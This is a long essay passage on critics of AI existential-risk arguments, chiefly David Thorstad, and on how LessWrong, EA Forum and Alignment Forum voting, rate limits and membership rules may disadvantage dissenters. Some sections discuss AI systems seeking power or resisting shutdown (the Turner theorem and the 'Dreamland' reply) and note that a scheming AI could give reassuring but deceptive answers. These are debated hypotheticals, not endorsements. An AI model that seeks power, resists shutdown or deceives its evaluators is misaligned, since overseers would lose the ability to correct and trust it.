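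The same test applies to their opponents, since MIRI depends on donors who think AI is dangerous and safety researchers' jobs depend on there being a problem to solve. Barnett was already arguing in early 2024, before he co-founded Mechanize, that scheming probably wouldn't lead to human extinction, so he can't have first come to that view because of the company.

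## Philosophers in effective altruism who doubted the AI risk arguments

Unlike the Mechanize founders, David Thorstad reached conclusions that went against his financial interests. In 2020 he took a research post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which effective altruists mostly funded. The institute was the academic home of longtermism, the view that making the far future go well should be a major moral priority, or in stronger versions by far the biggest one. In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he said he started working on longtermism because it was part of the job. He later wrote several papers against its stronger versions and against arguments for AI risk that many longtermists rely on.

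Thorstad is now an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University. His blog, Reflective Altruism, explains his papers and criticises the wider movement. He thinks people greatly exaggerate existential risk, and he would rather see the money go to fighting poverty and disease. He is more a dissenter than an optimist, because he mostly argues that nobody has made the case for disaster and makes few predictions about how AI will behave.

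### Whether intelligence can explode

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, challenged the idea that self-improving AI will get smarter at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He granted that machines might approach human intelligence and disputed only the growth after that.

The growth has to be extraordinary. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to increase a thousandfold. Most advocates have faster, hyperbolic growth in mind, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity on a particular date. In one model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Curves like this can fit the data for a while and then fail badly. World population really was growing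 hyperbolically in 1960, when a famous model implied that it would be infinite by 2026.

Thorstad's first reason for doubt was that such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence. The other four were about what slows growth down:

- **Good ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
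- **One slow step can hold up everything.** If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process is only ten times faster.
- **Hardware runs into physical limits.** Chips need energy, materials and factories, and transistors are already close to the size of atoms.
- **More computing power doesn't buy proportionally more intelligence.** In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear improvements. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

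Thorstad then turned to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that a 10 percent more intelligent designer would build a system more than 10 percent better. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that this was a single observation from the beginning of the field, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

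These are good reasons to doubt that growth would stay hyperbolic for long, but they are less persuasive against a shorter burst. According to a study Thorstad cites, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving exponentially because companies spent far more on the research. AI that can do research would also add a huge amount of effort. The paper doesn't settle whether it would add effort faster than the problems get harder, which is the key question. It also doesn't address the fear of a gradual loss of control.

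Thorstad told Into AI Safety that he usually gets one of two responses. Some people say they never meant growth that fast, which he considers backpedalling. Others sympathise but say they have better reasons to worry about AI. A few have built rival growth models, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that research on the question continues. But the usual responses resemble the earlier shift away from foom, when people dropped a premise but remained worried about AI.

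### Why high risk can make safety work less valuable

In a second argument, Thorstad accepts that the danger is high. "High risk, low reward", a paper summarised by Thorstad (2024) in *Blog update*, argues that the likelier humanity is to destroy itself, the less valuable it is to reduce the risk, contrary to what most people assume.

A simple version of the calculation assumes that every century carries the same risk, *r*, of ending humanity, and that every century people survive is equally valuable. The expected number of centuries they survive is then:

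(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*) / *r*

At a risk of 20 percent per century, people can expect to survive for 0.8 / 0.2, or four, centuries. If someone removed all the risk from this century but couldn't change later ones, people would be sure to survive this century and could expect four more after it, for a total of five. The gain is exactly one century whatever the risk per century, *r*, is. That would be a wonderful achievement, but it would add far fewer lives than the astronomical numbers in longtermist calculations.

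A project that cuts this century's risk by one percentage point would gain much less:

| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Expected centuries | Gain from cutting this century's risk by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 0.05 centuries |
| 1% | 1% | 99 | 1 century |
| 20% | 0.002% | 40,000 | 500 centuries |

If risk stays constant, the project is worth a twentieth as much on the pessimist's assumptions in the first row as on the optimist's in the second. Thorstad compares this to falling ill in your nineties, when a cure adds less time to your life because another illness will soon follow.

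The last row avoids the problem by assuming that the danger is temporary, so surviving it makes an enormous future possible. This "time of perils" hypothesis is a strong one, because it requires risk to be high now, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and stay that low for perhaps a million years or more.

The most popular reason to expect such a fall is that AI, if it doesn't kill us, will become capable enough to protect us from everything else. Thorstad answers that only an intelligence explosion would give AI that much power. His two arguments are therefore stronger together, because someone who drops the intelligence explosion from their argument to make their fears more plausible may also lose their reason to think preventing disaster would secure a vast future.

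The argument is not an objection to the basic case for AI risk, since it would work equally well if AI were likely to kill everyone. It also does not weaken the most ordinary reason to prevent that, which is that billions of people alive now want to keep living.

### "Refuted before it was written"

The community was open about this work. In May 2024, the institute posted Harris's summary of the singularity paper on the EA Forum (Harris 2024, *Summary*), where it scored 47. Thorstad's update that December scored 98. Effective altruists invited him to speak at their conferences, and he gave interviews to several podcasts, including one devoted to critiques of the movement.

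Getting a response to the papers was harder. One philosopher commented on the update that the major organisations seemed to have briefly acknowledged the papers and "then simply ignored" them. The commenter had expected longtermists to respond with new calculations including the risks Thorstad said they had left out, but hadn't seen any.

In May 2025 another forum member asked, in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), whether any leading organisation or longtermist had replied beyond comments on the forum. He thought it was great that the institute had employed someone to harshly criticise its best-known theory, but saw little point in asking for serious criticism if people then mostly ignored it. The question scored 117.

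The top answer, with a score of 148, came from Philip Trammell, who knew Thorstad well. Trammell thought that earlier work had refuted every important argument in Thorstad's papers on longtermism. He thought people who knew that work would skim a new paper, find nothing new and move on, while newcomers would assume that nobody had an answer.

Trammell's example was "The Scope of Longtermism", in which Thorstad argues that we can rarely find an action whose long-term benefits far outweigh everything else. Trammell pointed to an older paper in which the philosopher Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill argued that a donation to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long term as a donation to GiveWell's top charity does in the short term. Any donor can choose asteroid monitoring, so if Greaves and MacAskill are right, longtermism holds for every decision about where to donate.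 Thorstad had accepted that an earlier government asteroid survey was a good example, but never explained why the same reasoning didn't apply to donors today.

Other commenters found this evasive, because longtermists mostly fund work on AI, and we can predict an asteroid's path far better than the effects of an AI project. Trammell answered that he wasn't defending AI work, or even longtermism, only saying that this paper had failed to answer the earlier one. He has a good case on that point, but an argument about asteroids can't refute Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion or show that the time of perils is real.

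In November, Trammell emailed Thorstad a specific objection to the time of perils paper, and he followed up in February. Thorstad said only that he was too busy to consider it.

Ryan Greenblatt's answer, which scored 53, addressed two of the arguments Mathers had listed. On continuing risk, he linked to a reply by the researcher Carl Shulman. On population, Thorstad had objected that birth rates fall as countries get richer, so we can't assume the future will be as crowded as its resources allow. Greenblatt replied that low fertility probably won't last, because people who have more children will make up a growing share of later generations. He also pointed out that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Another commenter suggested an earlier paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, which gives Thorstad considerable support. In it, Tarsney found that the case for longtermism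 might depend on debatable facts or on a willingness to pursue tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

Trammell later explained why no one had replied directly to the arguments. At first, the experts saw nothing that needed a reply. By the time the arguments had spread and Thorstad had made some new ones, most of the few people who worked on the foundations of longtermism had switched to philosophy about AI, because AI was advancing faster than they had expected.

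### Is a 1 percent chance enough?

The best philosophical reply came from Richard Yetter-Chappell, who argued on his blog that Thorstad had misunderstood what he needed to prove. In the published paper, Thorstad had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and the arguments for it inconclusive. But even a small chance of an enormous future can dominate the calculation. If we give the scenario in the last row of the table a 1 percent chance of being true, cutting the risk by one percentage point gains about five expected centuries, a hundred times the gain under constant risk.

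Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) called this "the nontrivial probability gambit". He thought people were entitled to a figure like 1 percent only if they argued for it. He argued that anyone can make up a story with high stakes, such as one in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. Most such stories must have a tiny probability, because they can't all be true. In the table's example, the time of perils hypothesis only doubles the value of the project if its probability is one in 10,000, and hardly changes it if its probability is one in a billion.

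He also objected to people repeatedly replying that their projects would still beat the alternatives after a large discount. He imagines longtermists who believe their projects are 15 orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. Those projects might still come out ahead after losing eight orders of magnitude to his argument about population, or nine to his argument about the time of perils, but not after losing both. He calls his strategy "shedding zeros" and is writing a book structured around it.

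Yetter-Chappell replied that the post misrepresented him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works and had used the 1 percent as an illustration. He also asked why Thorstad's sense of what is implausible should be the default. Mathers checked the paper and agreed that it didn't clearly acknowledge the point, though he doubted that Thorstad had missed it. But he thought the carols were a poor comparison, because people generally want humanity to survive and will try to make it safer, whereas hardly anyone wants compulsory carols.

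Yetter-Chappell was right about the original paper, because showing that a hypothesis is probably false isn't enough to remove it from the calculation. But as Thorstad pointed out, the calculation then depends on a number nobody has justified. The exchange did little to resolve their remaining disagreement about how likely the time of perils is.

### Wanting power and taking over

The basic case also relies on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separated three claims that people often run together:

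1. Power would help AI systems achieve a wide range of goals.
2. AI systems would therefore be likely to pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, people would permanently lose control.

Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might likewise find power useful and still not want it at our expense. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that an AI would seek power at our expense, and he thinks its defenders have mostly supported the claim that power would be useful to it.

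They might reply that a badly trained AI wouldn't share those scruples. Thorstad accepts that training will often go slightly wrong. An AI that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea has the wrong goals, but it wouldn't overthrow anyone. He doubts that the errors would be large enough to cause a catastrophe, because language models understand morality quite well. He told GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. This is weak evidence, because a scheming AI would probably give the same answer.

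He is more convincing about the mathematics. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain sense, keeping options open is the best strategy for most possible goals. In a simplified example, an AI can either switch itself off or enter a room with three places to stay. If we pick its favourite of these four outcomes at random, it will prefer the room three times out of four. Turner's team took results like this as a reason to expect AI to resist being shut down.

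Thorstad answered by replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the AI can never leave, in each of which it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room still has three, a favourite state chosen at random will be in Dreamland 97 times out of 100. If defenders of the theorem accept this, then engineers could make AI safe by building it a Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a clever AI would see that all those states are much the same, but then we can infer little from the number of states about whether it would resist being switched off. Belrose and Pope found the same problem with counting possible schemers.

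The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. As Thorstad reports, Gallow found that such an agent may tend to keep its options open. But getting rid of people might reduce its options, since it would have fewer others to deal with. And an agent that prefers to keep its options open isn't necessarily determined to make them as secure as possible. On this account, agents with random goals would share some tendencies, but it would take a further argument to show that those tendencies lead to conquest.

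Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gave the sceptics a more worried answer. Tarsney found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thought it might not help much with prediction, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. A chemistry laboratory and a newspaper, for example, both give power, but for different purposes. The claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents people fear most. This doesn't refute Thorstad's example of the bank robber, who might turn down absolute power too, but it does suggest that results about weaker agents could be falsely reassuring.

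### Garfinkel's scrutiny of the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel had raised many of these doubts earlier. He worked closer to the centre of the field, as a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. In 2018 he gave a talk to effective altruists called "How sure are we about this AI stuff?", and in 2020 he discussed the classic arguments at length on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

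He thought the arguments in *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's early writing relied too heavily on the assumption of a fast takeoff. They also tended to assume that engineers would develop an AI's abilities and goals separately. In practice, he argued, engineers improve both together, and a system that badly misunderstands what people want often isn't much use. He was also uneasy that so many people had chosen careers based on arguments that few had examined closely. But he still thought work on AI risk was worthwhile.

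Garfinkel went on to lead the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the best-known institutes in the field. His career is strong evidence that people can question the classic arguments without being shut out, but weaker evidence about what happens to people who conclude that the field should shrink, because he never said that.

### Where the critics got their answers

Thorstad and his opponents differ on what counts as a reply. He chooses which arguments to answer largely by whether their authors can publish them in top journals and conferences. When a forum member asked him in 2024 about an argument that evolution would favour selfish AI, Thorstad said he'd be happy to respond once it met that standard, which he doubted it would. He explained that academics are sceptical of arguments that don't meet it, and that answering them does little for an academic's career.

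Most of the replies to him have been comments and blog posts, so he can say that his opponents haven't answered him properly, while they can say that he ignores their best arguments. The dispute over power-seeking has gone better because philosophers on both sides wrote papers about the same claim. This let them define their disagreement, and Tarsney's paper gives sceptics something precise to criticise.

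Journals can keep criticism out too. Thorstad wrote in a forum comment that the most common reason leading journals reject his papers on effective altruism is that editors or referees think the ideas he criticises are too poor to deserve a response. One editor described the arguments that his paper on power-seeking criticises as "verging from silly napkin-math, to speculative metaphysics", and worried that publishing even a takedown would make them look respectable. If other editors feel the same way, some good criticism of AI risk is never published because editors already agree with it.

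Mathers doubted that this contempt was universal. Bostrom is one of the most cited philosophers alive, Chalmers is among the most respected, and papers on longtermism regularly appear in leading journals. Thorstad himself has published in *Ethics*, one of the best journals in moral philosophy.

By the standard used here, the community partly engaged with Thorstad. Several people answered specific arguments, and some of their answers were good. But they spoke for themselves, often about one paper at a time, and no organisation whose spending depended on the outcome gave a considered reply to Mathers's thread.

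### What a university post protects

Thorstad was on a temporary contract at the institute when he began criticising its central idea. He has kept receiving money from the people he criticises. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on AI safety, paid for his research on power-seeking, and another funder, Manifund, once gave the blog twice what he had asked for. In *Getting it right (Part 4)*, a March 2026 post, he praised effective altruists for listening to critics better than most groups do, and counted at least 115 EA Forum posts that discussed his work.

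He was less relaxed in an earlier comment on the forum post *who is uncomfortable critiquing who around ea*, written when the blog was still called Ineffective Altruism. He said he kept being surprised by how receptive people were, but admitted that he had been frightened at times and couldn't promise that he would never be sanctioned. Another critic in the discussion, who also had a doctorate in philosophy, said he knew many people who found longtermism implausible but had decided it wasn't smart to say so, and he thought that was reasonable. Cremer and Kemp had heard similar fears about funders.

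Academic philosophers have less reason for those fears, because a good paper against longtermism can help them get a job or promotion even if it annoys the movement's donors. But they also have to satisfy referees. Thorstad says he keeps his own probability estimates out of his papers because referees would object that he hadn't justified them. One referee told him that a draft was too soft on longtermism, and he changed the wording.

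Thorstad's post isn't all that secure, either. He did not have tenure when he was interviewed in 2025, and for that reason he declined to give his opinion on one subject, an agreement that the Trump administration had offered to Vanderbilt. He spoke freely about AI and about the donors who were paying for his research.

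## Whether voting, moderation and membership rules filter out dissent

A university job protects a critic like Thorstad from forum readers' disapproval, but most of the other dissenters argued mainly on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. The sites' rules on voting, posting limits and membership don't mention users' opinions of AI, but the rules could still put dissenters at a disadvantage if the people applying them mostly share one view and judge opposing arguments a little too harshly.

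### How votes become karma

A reader clicks once for a normal vote and holds the button down for a strong one. A user's karma is the net total of the votes they have received, and votes from users with more karma count for more. jimrandomh and others give the scale on LessWrong's page about vote strength. Some of the steps are:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 1 point |
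| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page gives the same scale. A user with 10,000 karma can therefore cancel nine newcomers' upvotes with one strong downvote. In the EA Forum thread *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one commenter was amazed that insiders could have 16 times an outsider's voting power, and thought it obviously encouraged groupthink. Another commenter said the real gap was smaller, because nobody on that forum had even 25,000 karma at the time. A third compared LessWrong, which uses the same software, to a walled garden with walls low enough to climb.

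The weighting can reinforce itself, because people who write what established users like gain karma, which makes their own votes count for more. But a strong upvote is worth as much as a strong downvote, so the weighting hurts dissenters only if high-karma users are more hostile to them than other readers are. One EA Forum reader suggested limiting the effect by counting at most a third of the votes on each side as strong. Three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 points would then take away 13 points instead of 24, because the second and third would count as ordinary votes worth 2 points each.

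Both forums also let readers vote on whether they agree with a comment, separately from the main vote on whether it adds to the discussion. Only the main vote counts towards karma and rate limits, so readers can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject.

In practice, people mix up karma and agreement votes. One LessWrong user said they preferred to recommend comments they agreed with, other things being equal, and an EA Forum reader noticed that the two scores usually moved together. When the EA Forum introduced agreement voting, it covered only comments, so it didn't help people who dissented in essays.

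Separate votes for karma and agreement may also make the forums look more tolerant than they are. In *Andrew Critch's Shortform*, Critch, an AI researcher, asked LessWrong users to name something they believed that would get negative karma if they said it in earnest. One answer was that Yudkowsky was deeply irrational in some ways and should be humbler. In *J's Shortform*, the user J warned that giving a true example of an unpopular view was a trap. J claimed that safe examples get upvotes for karma and downvotes for agreement, which lets everyone feel open-minded, while sincere ones get strong downvotes and probably a rate limit. This is one annoyed user's theory, but it would explain how a forum's users could reward a lot of visible disagreement and still punish the kinds they mind most.

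Voters don't have to be dishonest for dissenters to lose out. One EA Forum user pointed out that on a controversial subject, people who downvote bad reasoning will mostly end up downvoting what they disagree with, because that is the reasoning that looks bad to them. Suppose 80 of an essay's 100 readers are worried about AI and 20 are not. Each reader upvotes a good essay 80 percent of the time if it supports their own view and 60 percent of the time if it doesn't, and otherwise downvotes it. With one point per vote, two equally good essays would score:

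| | Upvotes | Downvotes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried essay | 64 + 12 = 76 | 24 | +52 |
| Sceptical essay | 48 + 16 = 64 | 36 | +28 |

The sceptical essay gets a respectable score, and its author would have no obvious grounds for complaint, but it earns only slightly more than half the points it would have earned by arguing the other side. If readers were evenly split, both essays would score +40.

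Some voting habits may reward criticism rather than filter it out. A LessWrong moderator once worried that superficial criticism of other people's posts had become too reliable a way to earn karma and, through karma, too much control over the site.

### What a low score does

LessWrong's automatic limits work by counting votes. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* gives the rules as of 25 January 2025. Most of them use "recent karma", the net votes on a user's last 20 posts and comments, leaving out the user's own upvotes. Several also require a minimum number of different downvoters. The limits on comments are:

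| Trigger | Downvoters needed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | None | 3 a day |
| Total karma of −1 or lower | None | 1 a day |
| Recent karma of 1 or lower, for users with under 2,000 total | None | 3 a day |
| Recent karma of −1 or lower | 3 | 1 an hour |
| Recent karma of −5 or lower | 4 | 1 a day |
| Recent karma of −15 or lower, and total of 500 or lower | 4 | 1 every three days |
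| Past month's karma of −30 or lower, and total of −1 or lower | 5 | 1 a week |

Similar limits apply to posts. A new user can publish two a week, and someone with recent karma of −15 and four downvoters can publish one. For users with negative total karma, the limit tightens in stages to one post every four weeks at −60. A single post that scores −15 with four downvoters also restricts its author to one a week.

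Most of the limits based on recent karma don't apply to comments under a user's own posts, so a critic can usually keep defending an essay. The hourly limit still applies there, as do the limits on new users and on people with negative total karma.

At least one of the rules seems not to have changed since, though others may have. About a year after the list's last update, a reader complained that the site had limited them for a day although they met none of the conditions. They then found the reason on LessWrong's moderation page, which still included the third rule in the table. Under that rule, users get three comments a day unless their last 20 posts and comments have a net score of at least 2.

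Suppose nineteen of a user's last twenty comments score +1 and one, an unpopular argument that AI will be easy to control, scores −25. The user's recent karma is 19 − 25 = −6. If four people have downvoted those comments, the user can be limited to one comment a day. Four strong downvotes are also enough to produce the −25, if three come from readers with 1,000 karma, who subtract 6 points each, and one comes from a reader with 2,500, who subtracts 7.

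It isn't clear whether the limit would apply to someone with a good long-term record, and the LessWrong team member who wrote the rules admitted that the explanation "kinda sucks". They added in an edit that the escalating limits now affect only users with negative karma, because the team wanted to limit users only when a moderator would otherwise have considered a temporary ban. If that means total karma, most regular users are exempt. But the rule for −5 has no such condition. The next rule covers users with up to 500 karma, which would be pointless if only negative totals counted.

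The minimum number of downvoters is meant to stop one enemy from silencing someone, but the same team member conceded that it doesn't work well. People who comment a lot collect a few downvoters even when readers like most of what they write, and then one person's strong downvote can trigger the limit. The team member suggested a separate button for readers who think someone should comment less overall, with the limit depending on how many people press it. A user who had run into the limit doubted this would help, because few readers would look through a person's history before pressing the button.

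The same user sourly advised other commenters to give any dumb comment under their posts a strong downvote and move on. The user also told them to avoid writing comments that get no votes, since these push their popular comments out of the last twenty. But the user recommended writing such comments once a limit is in place, because they push out unpopular comments too.

Another team member thought the limits affected very few people, but accepted that even rare limits could discourage others in ways nobody measures. One reader replied that they had waited seven days to post their disagreement, and blamed a single downvoter for the limit. The team disputed that explanation, but the team member was surprised that one exchange could lead to such a harsh limit and promised to raise it with colleagues.

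These rules are most likely to limit people who divide readers. Uncontroversial commenters will rarely get a −25, but an optimist who argues with worried readers every week eventually might. A single comment at +30 would more than offset that, and the team believes that good contrarian comments often score that high. A merely competent optimist could therefore spend weeks under a limit that someone who is sometimes brilliant and sometimes annoying could avoid.

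### The April 2024 dispute

In April 2024 a LessWrong user complained publicly about limits that moderators had imposed on him manually. They had restricted him twice before, and he said they had never given an example of what he had done wrong.

A moderator explained that the team was testing a rule that flagged anyone whose comments had drawn about five downvotes from users with more than 1,000 karma, counting only comments from the past year with negative scores. Moderators reviewed each case and limited 60 percent of the flagged users. They left the rest alone, so even the team didn't treat experienced users' downvotes as a reliable guide. The moderator didn't think the rule had "an amazing track record so far".

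Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, made the decisions. He wrote that he tried hard not to build an echo chamber, and that he felt he set a substantially higher bar for restricting people who disagreed with him than for those who agreed. He was comfortable judging people's reasoning but not their conclusions. If moderators ever restricted someone for an opinion that seemed wrong but came from fairly sane reasoning, he wanted users to push back.

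That is a good policy, but anyone who shares the consensus will find it hard to tell the two apart. Habryka could only report how high his bar felt to him.

His other principles made his decisions hard for anyone else to check. He worked from precedents instead of fixed rules, because people go right up to the limit of any clear rule. He thought he owed long-standing users an explanation but new ones very little. After spending hundreds of hours giving people individual feedback, he had also concluded that it rarely helped. This is understandable from someone who has to keep a popular forum readable, but a dissenter who is limited without being told why will naturally suspect that their views were the reason.

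The complainant had expected to find that moderators were targeting people for their views on AI, but he changed his mind after going through more than a dozen restricted accounts and finding "plenty" of pessimists among them. He described four as taking the "doomer" view. He thought one user had been limited because of a heavily downvoted comment about AI. That user, whose view he considered reasonable, had posted "Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment" the previous autumn. Others had apparently annoyed readers by defending religion, posting what looked like advertisements or writing at great length.

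The list is evidence against a simple purge of optimists, but it can't rule out a milder bias, because nobody knows how many optimists and pessimists were commenting at the time. Suppose moderators restricted four pessimists and one optimist. If the site had four times as many pessimists as optimists, the two groups were equally likely to be restricted. If it had twenty times as many, an optimist was five times as likely to be restricted as a pessimist. One more or one fewer optimist on the list would also change the answer, so the sample is too small to settle the question.

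The complainant also mentioned Nora Belrose, who had published her attack on the counting argument five weeks earlier. He considered her one of the site's best contributors on how AI systems work, and told readers to look at the "wall of downvotes" on her comments. He gave no figures, and didn't say whether readers had rated her comments as low in value or only marked that they disagreed. She wasn't one of the restricted users. On the EA Forum, Belrose had 297 karma by January 2025, so her upvotes there easily outweighed her downvotes. Readers may well have downvoted her heavily in particular threads, but that didn't stop her from being heard.

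Some of the replies described how people learn to fit in. One long-time user recalled getting many downvotes in 2009 and taking advice to read the site's founding essays with some reverence. The advice worked and the user was glad to have followed it, but felt that doing so had made them a bit less kind to people very different from themselves. The same advice might make a newcomer a better critic, or it might gradually lead them to stop criticizing.

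Another person wrote that they had stopped taking part after a limit was placed on them, and said they were neither ignorant nor acting in bad faith but "just don't fully agree". The same comment compared the site's founder to a less successful L. Ron Hubbard. Readers could just as plausibly have disliked the insults as the opinions.

Conduct rules can also exclude people whose main contribution is criticism. In August 2025 LessWrong banned Said Achmiz, a long-time user known for demanding examples and definitions from other writers. The dispute had nothing to do with AI optimism. Hoffman (2025), in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, found Achmiz rude and annoying but called the proposed ban stupid. He thought the site suffered more from people whose bad comments upset nobody because they sided with whoever already had power. If he's right, moderators who act on complaints will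 notice irritating critics long before pleasant conformists, whatever the topic.

### What newcomers have to get past

A year before that dispute, many people had joined LessWrong to discuss AI. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, from April 2023, announced that new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and that people would need a little karma before they could vote. The team said it would judge newcomers' posts about AI more strictly than most other posts because there were so many.

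The team's list of common faults in those posts included dismissing AI risk as silly or calling its believers a doomsday cult. A moderator thought this was a fairly reasonable first reaction for an outsider, but too familiar to be worth publishing again. The list also included posts arguing that alignment was doomed. The moderator didn't strongly disagree with these posts but found most of them badly argued, which suggests that the filter caught poor writing on both sides.

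A newcomer could still challenge the consensus by addressing its arguments. The moderator said they would be fairly excited if someone disproved particular claims in Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", but warned that disproving one argument wouldn't make everyone relax, because there are many separate arguments for catastrophe. A draft message for rejected users denied that the team rejected posts for disagreeing, and advised critics to show that they understood why people held the view they were criticizing.

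That advice is sensible, but following it takes a lot of time. According to the draft, LessWrong's core readings run to more than half a million words, which would take over 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A moderator suggested that people whose posts on AI had fallen short do about 16 hours of background reading and four hours of serious thought before trying again. People who doubt the danger from AI have less reason to put in that time than people who fear it, so the requirement will turn away more doubters than believers even if moderators apply it fairly.

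The team acknowledged the danger of groupthink and planned to publish rejected posts so that anyone could check its decisions. The list is now public, but most of it probably has little to do with dissent. In *Raemon's Shortform*, the moderator Raemon estimated that the team looked at about 30 new users each morning and rejected more than half of them, and probably more than three-quarters, for posting AI-written text. A colleague gave lower figures for posts alone.

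### Who can post on the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum is much harder to get into. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, some 50 to 100 members can post and comment there without review, and can promote other people's work from LessWrong to the forum. New members usually need to have written a lot of good alignment research that several existing members are excited about. Members have mostly been people from organizations like MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, or their collaborators.

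Few people who reject the basic case will have that kind of record, but members may still be willing to hear criticism. When the forum was new, the team asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5. Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions scored 4.1, close behind new technical research at 4.2 to 4.4. Discussion of the most basic questions about advanced AI scored only 3.3. These users apparently liked debating their assumptions but were less interested in returning to the most basic questions.

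The membership rules were once stricter. In 2021 a doctoral student who studied the inner workings of neural networks complained that they had applied to join the forum three times without getting an answer. A member had to post a review of recent research that the two had written together, and the student couldn't reply to comments on it. When the member asked on the student's behalf, it turned out that nobody was in charge of admitting people. The student thought academics would take the field less seriously if they learned that its main forum had in effect been closed to outsiders for at least six months, and worried that it looked like an old boys' club.

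Habryka apologised and said the problem with replies was a bug, but he defended the closed membership. He said that when he was planning the forum, almost every researcher he consulted had told him they wouldn't join an open one because discussion on open sites was so poor. He compared the forum to a journal but argued that it was easier to take part in, since anyone could comment on LessWrong and moderators would promote the good comments.

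The student answered that anyone can submit a paper to a journal, even if few get in. They had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the forum. When they asked whether they were good enough to join, Habryka told them they weren't yet, but admitted that the team might have a blind spot about their kind of research.

A researcher who had helped design the system said it clearly wasn't working. The designers had wanted very high standards, which they found hard to spell out, and had hoped to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible.

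The team responded to the complaint by letting outsiders submit work directly, a change it had made by August 2021. Habryka had argued against this because rejections would make people angry and moderators couldn't explain every decision. Outsiders now get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if the answer is no, and their work appears on LessWrong either way. The student accepted that AI safety was important and was complaining about access, so the case is weak evidence of how the forum treats sceptics, but it does show that the team could change its mind in response to public criticism.

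A writer who is turned down therefore loses a specialist audience but can still publish. A one-sentence explanation wouldn't protect anyone from the annoyed moderators Alex Turner worried about, but others could read the rejected piece on LessWrong and judge for themselves.

Major critiques have also appeared on the Alignment Forum, including Belrose and Pope's post on counting arguments. Carlsmith, Hubinger and Turner argued about it in the comments, and Belrose answered them there.

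### How the critiques scored

Readers' votes on the best-known critiques are public. The figures below come from LessWrong's *AI Risk Skepticism* page in February 2026 and the EA Forum's *AI risk skepticism* page in September 2026. A dash means the page doesn't list the piece.

| Critique | LessWrong score | LessWrong comments | EA Forum score | EA Forum comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's counterarguments (2022) | 375 | 125 | 287 | 23 |
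| Pope's objections to Yudkowsky (2023) | 363 | 233 | 166 | 21 |
| Pope on evolution (April 2023) | 214 | 65 | 43 | 2 |
| Turner's memo (2024) | 173 | 96 | – | – |
| Belrose and Pope on counting arguments (2024) | 111 | 200 | 84 | 15 |
| Wheaton on scheming (2023) | 89 | 31 | 54 | 26 |
| Barnett and colleagues (2025) | – | – | 108 | 91 |
| Summary of Thorstad's singularity paper (2024) | – | – | 47 | 16 |
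| Extracts from Hanson's *Quillette* essay (2023) | – | – | 41 | 3 |

None of these pieces scored poorly. Turner's memo was still gaining votes and had reached 182 by August 2026, according to the list of related posts under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Pope's long attack on Yudkowsky's reasoning did almost as well on LessWrong as Grace's essay, although Pope was far more confident that the pessimists were wrong. This counts against the idea that LessWrong readers reward only critics who share most of their worries.

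The post on counting arguments scored 111, lower than Grace's essay, but drew many more comments, about 1.8 per point compared with one for every three points on Grace's. The score is net, so 111 could mean mild approval from nearly everyone or hundreds of points on each side. "Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment", by one of the users restricted in 2024, had even more comments per point, with 28 points and 129 comments. Its author had added a note to the title withdrawing that version, so the low score may have been fair.

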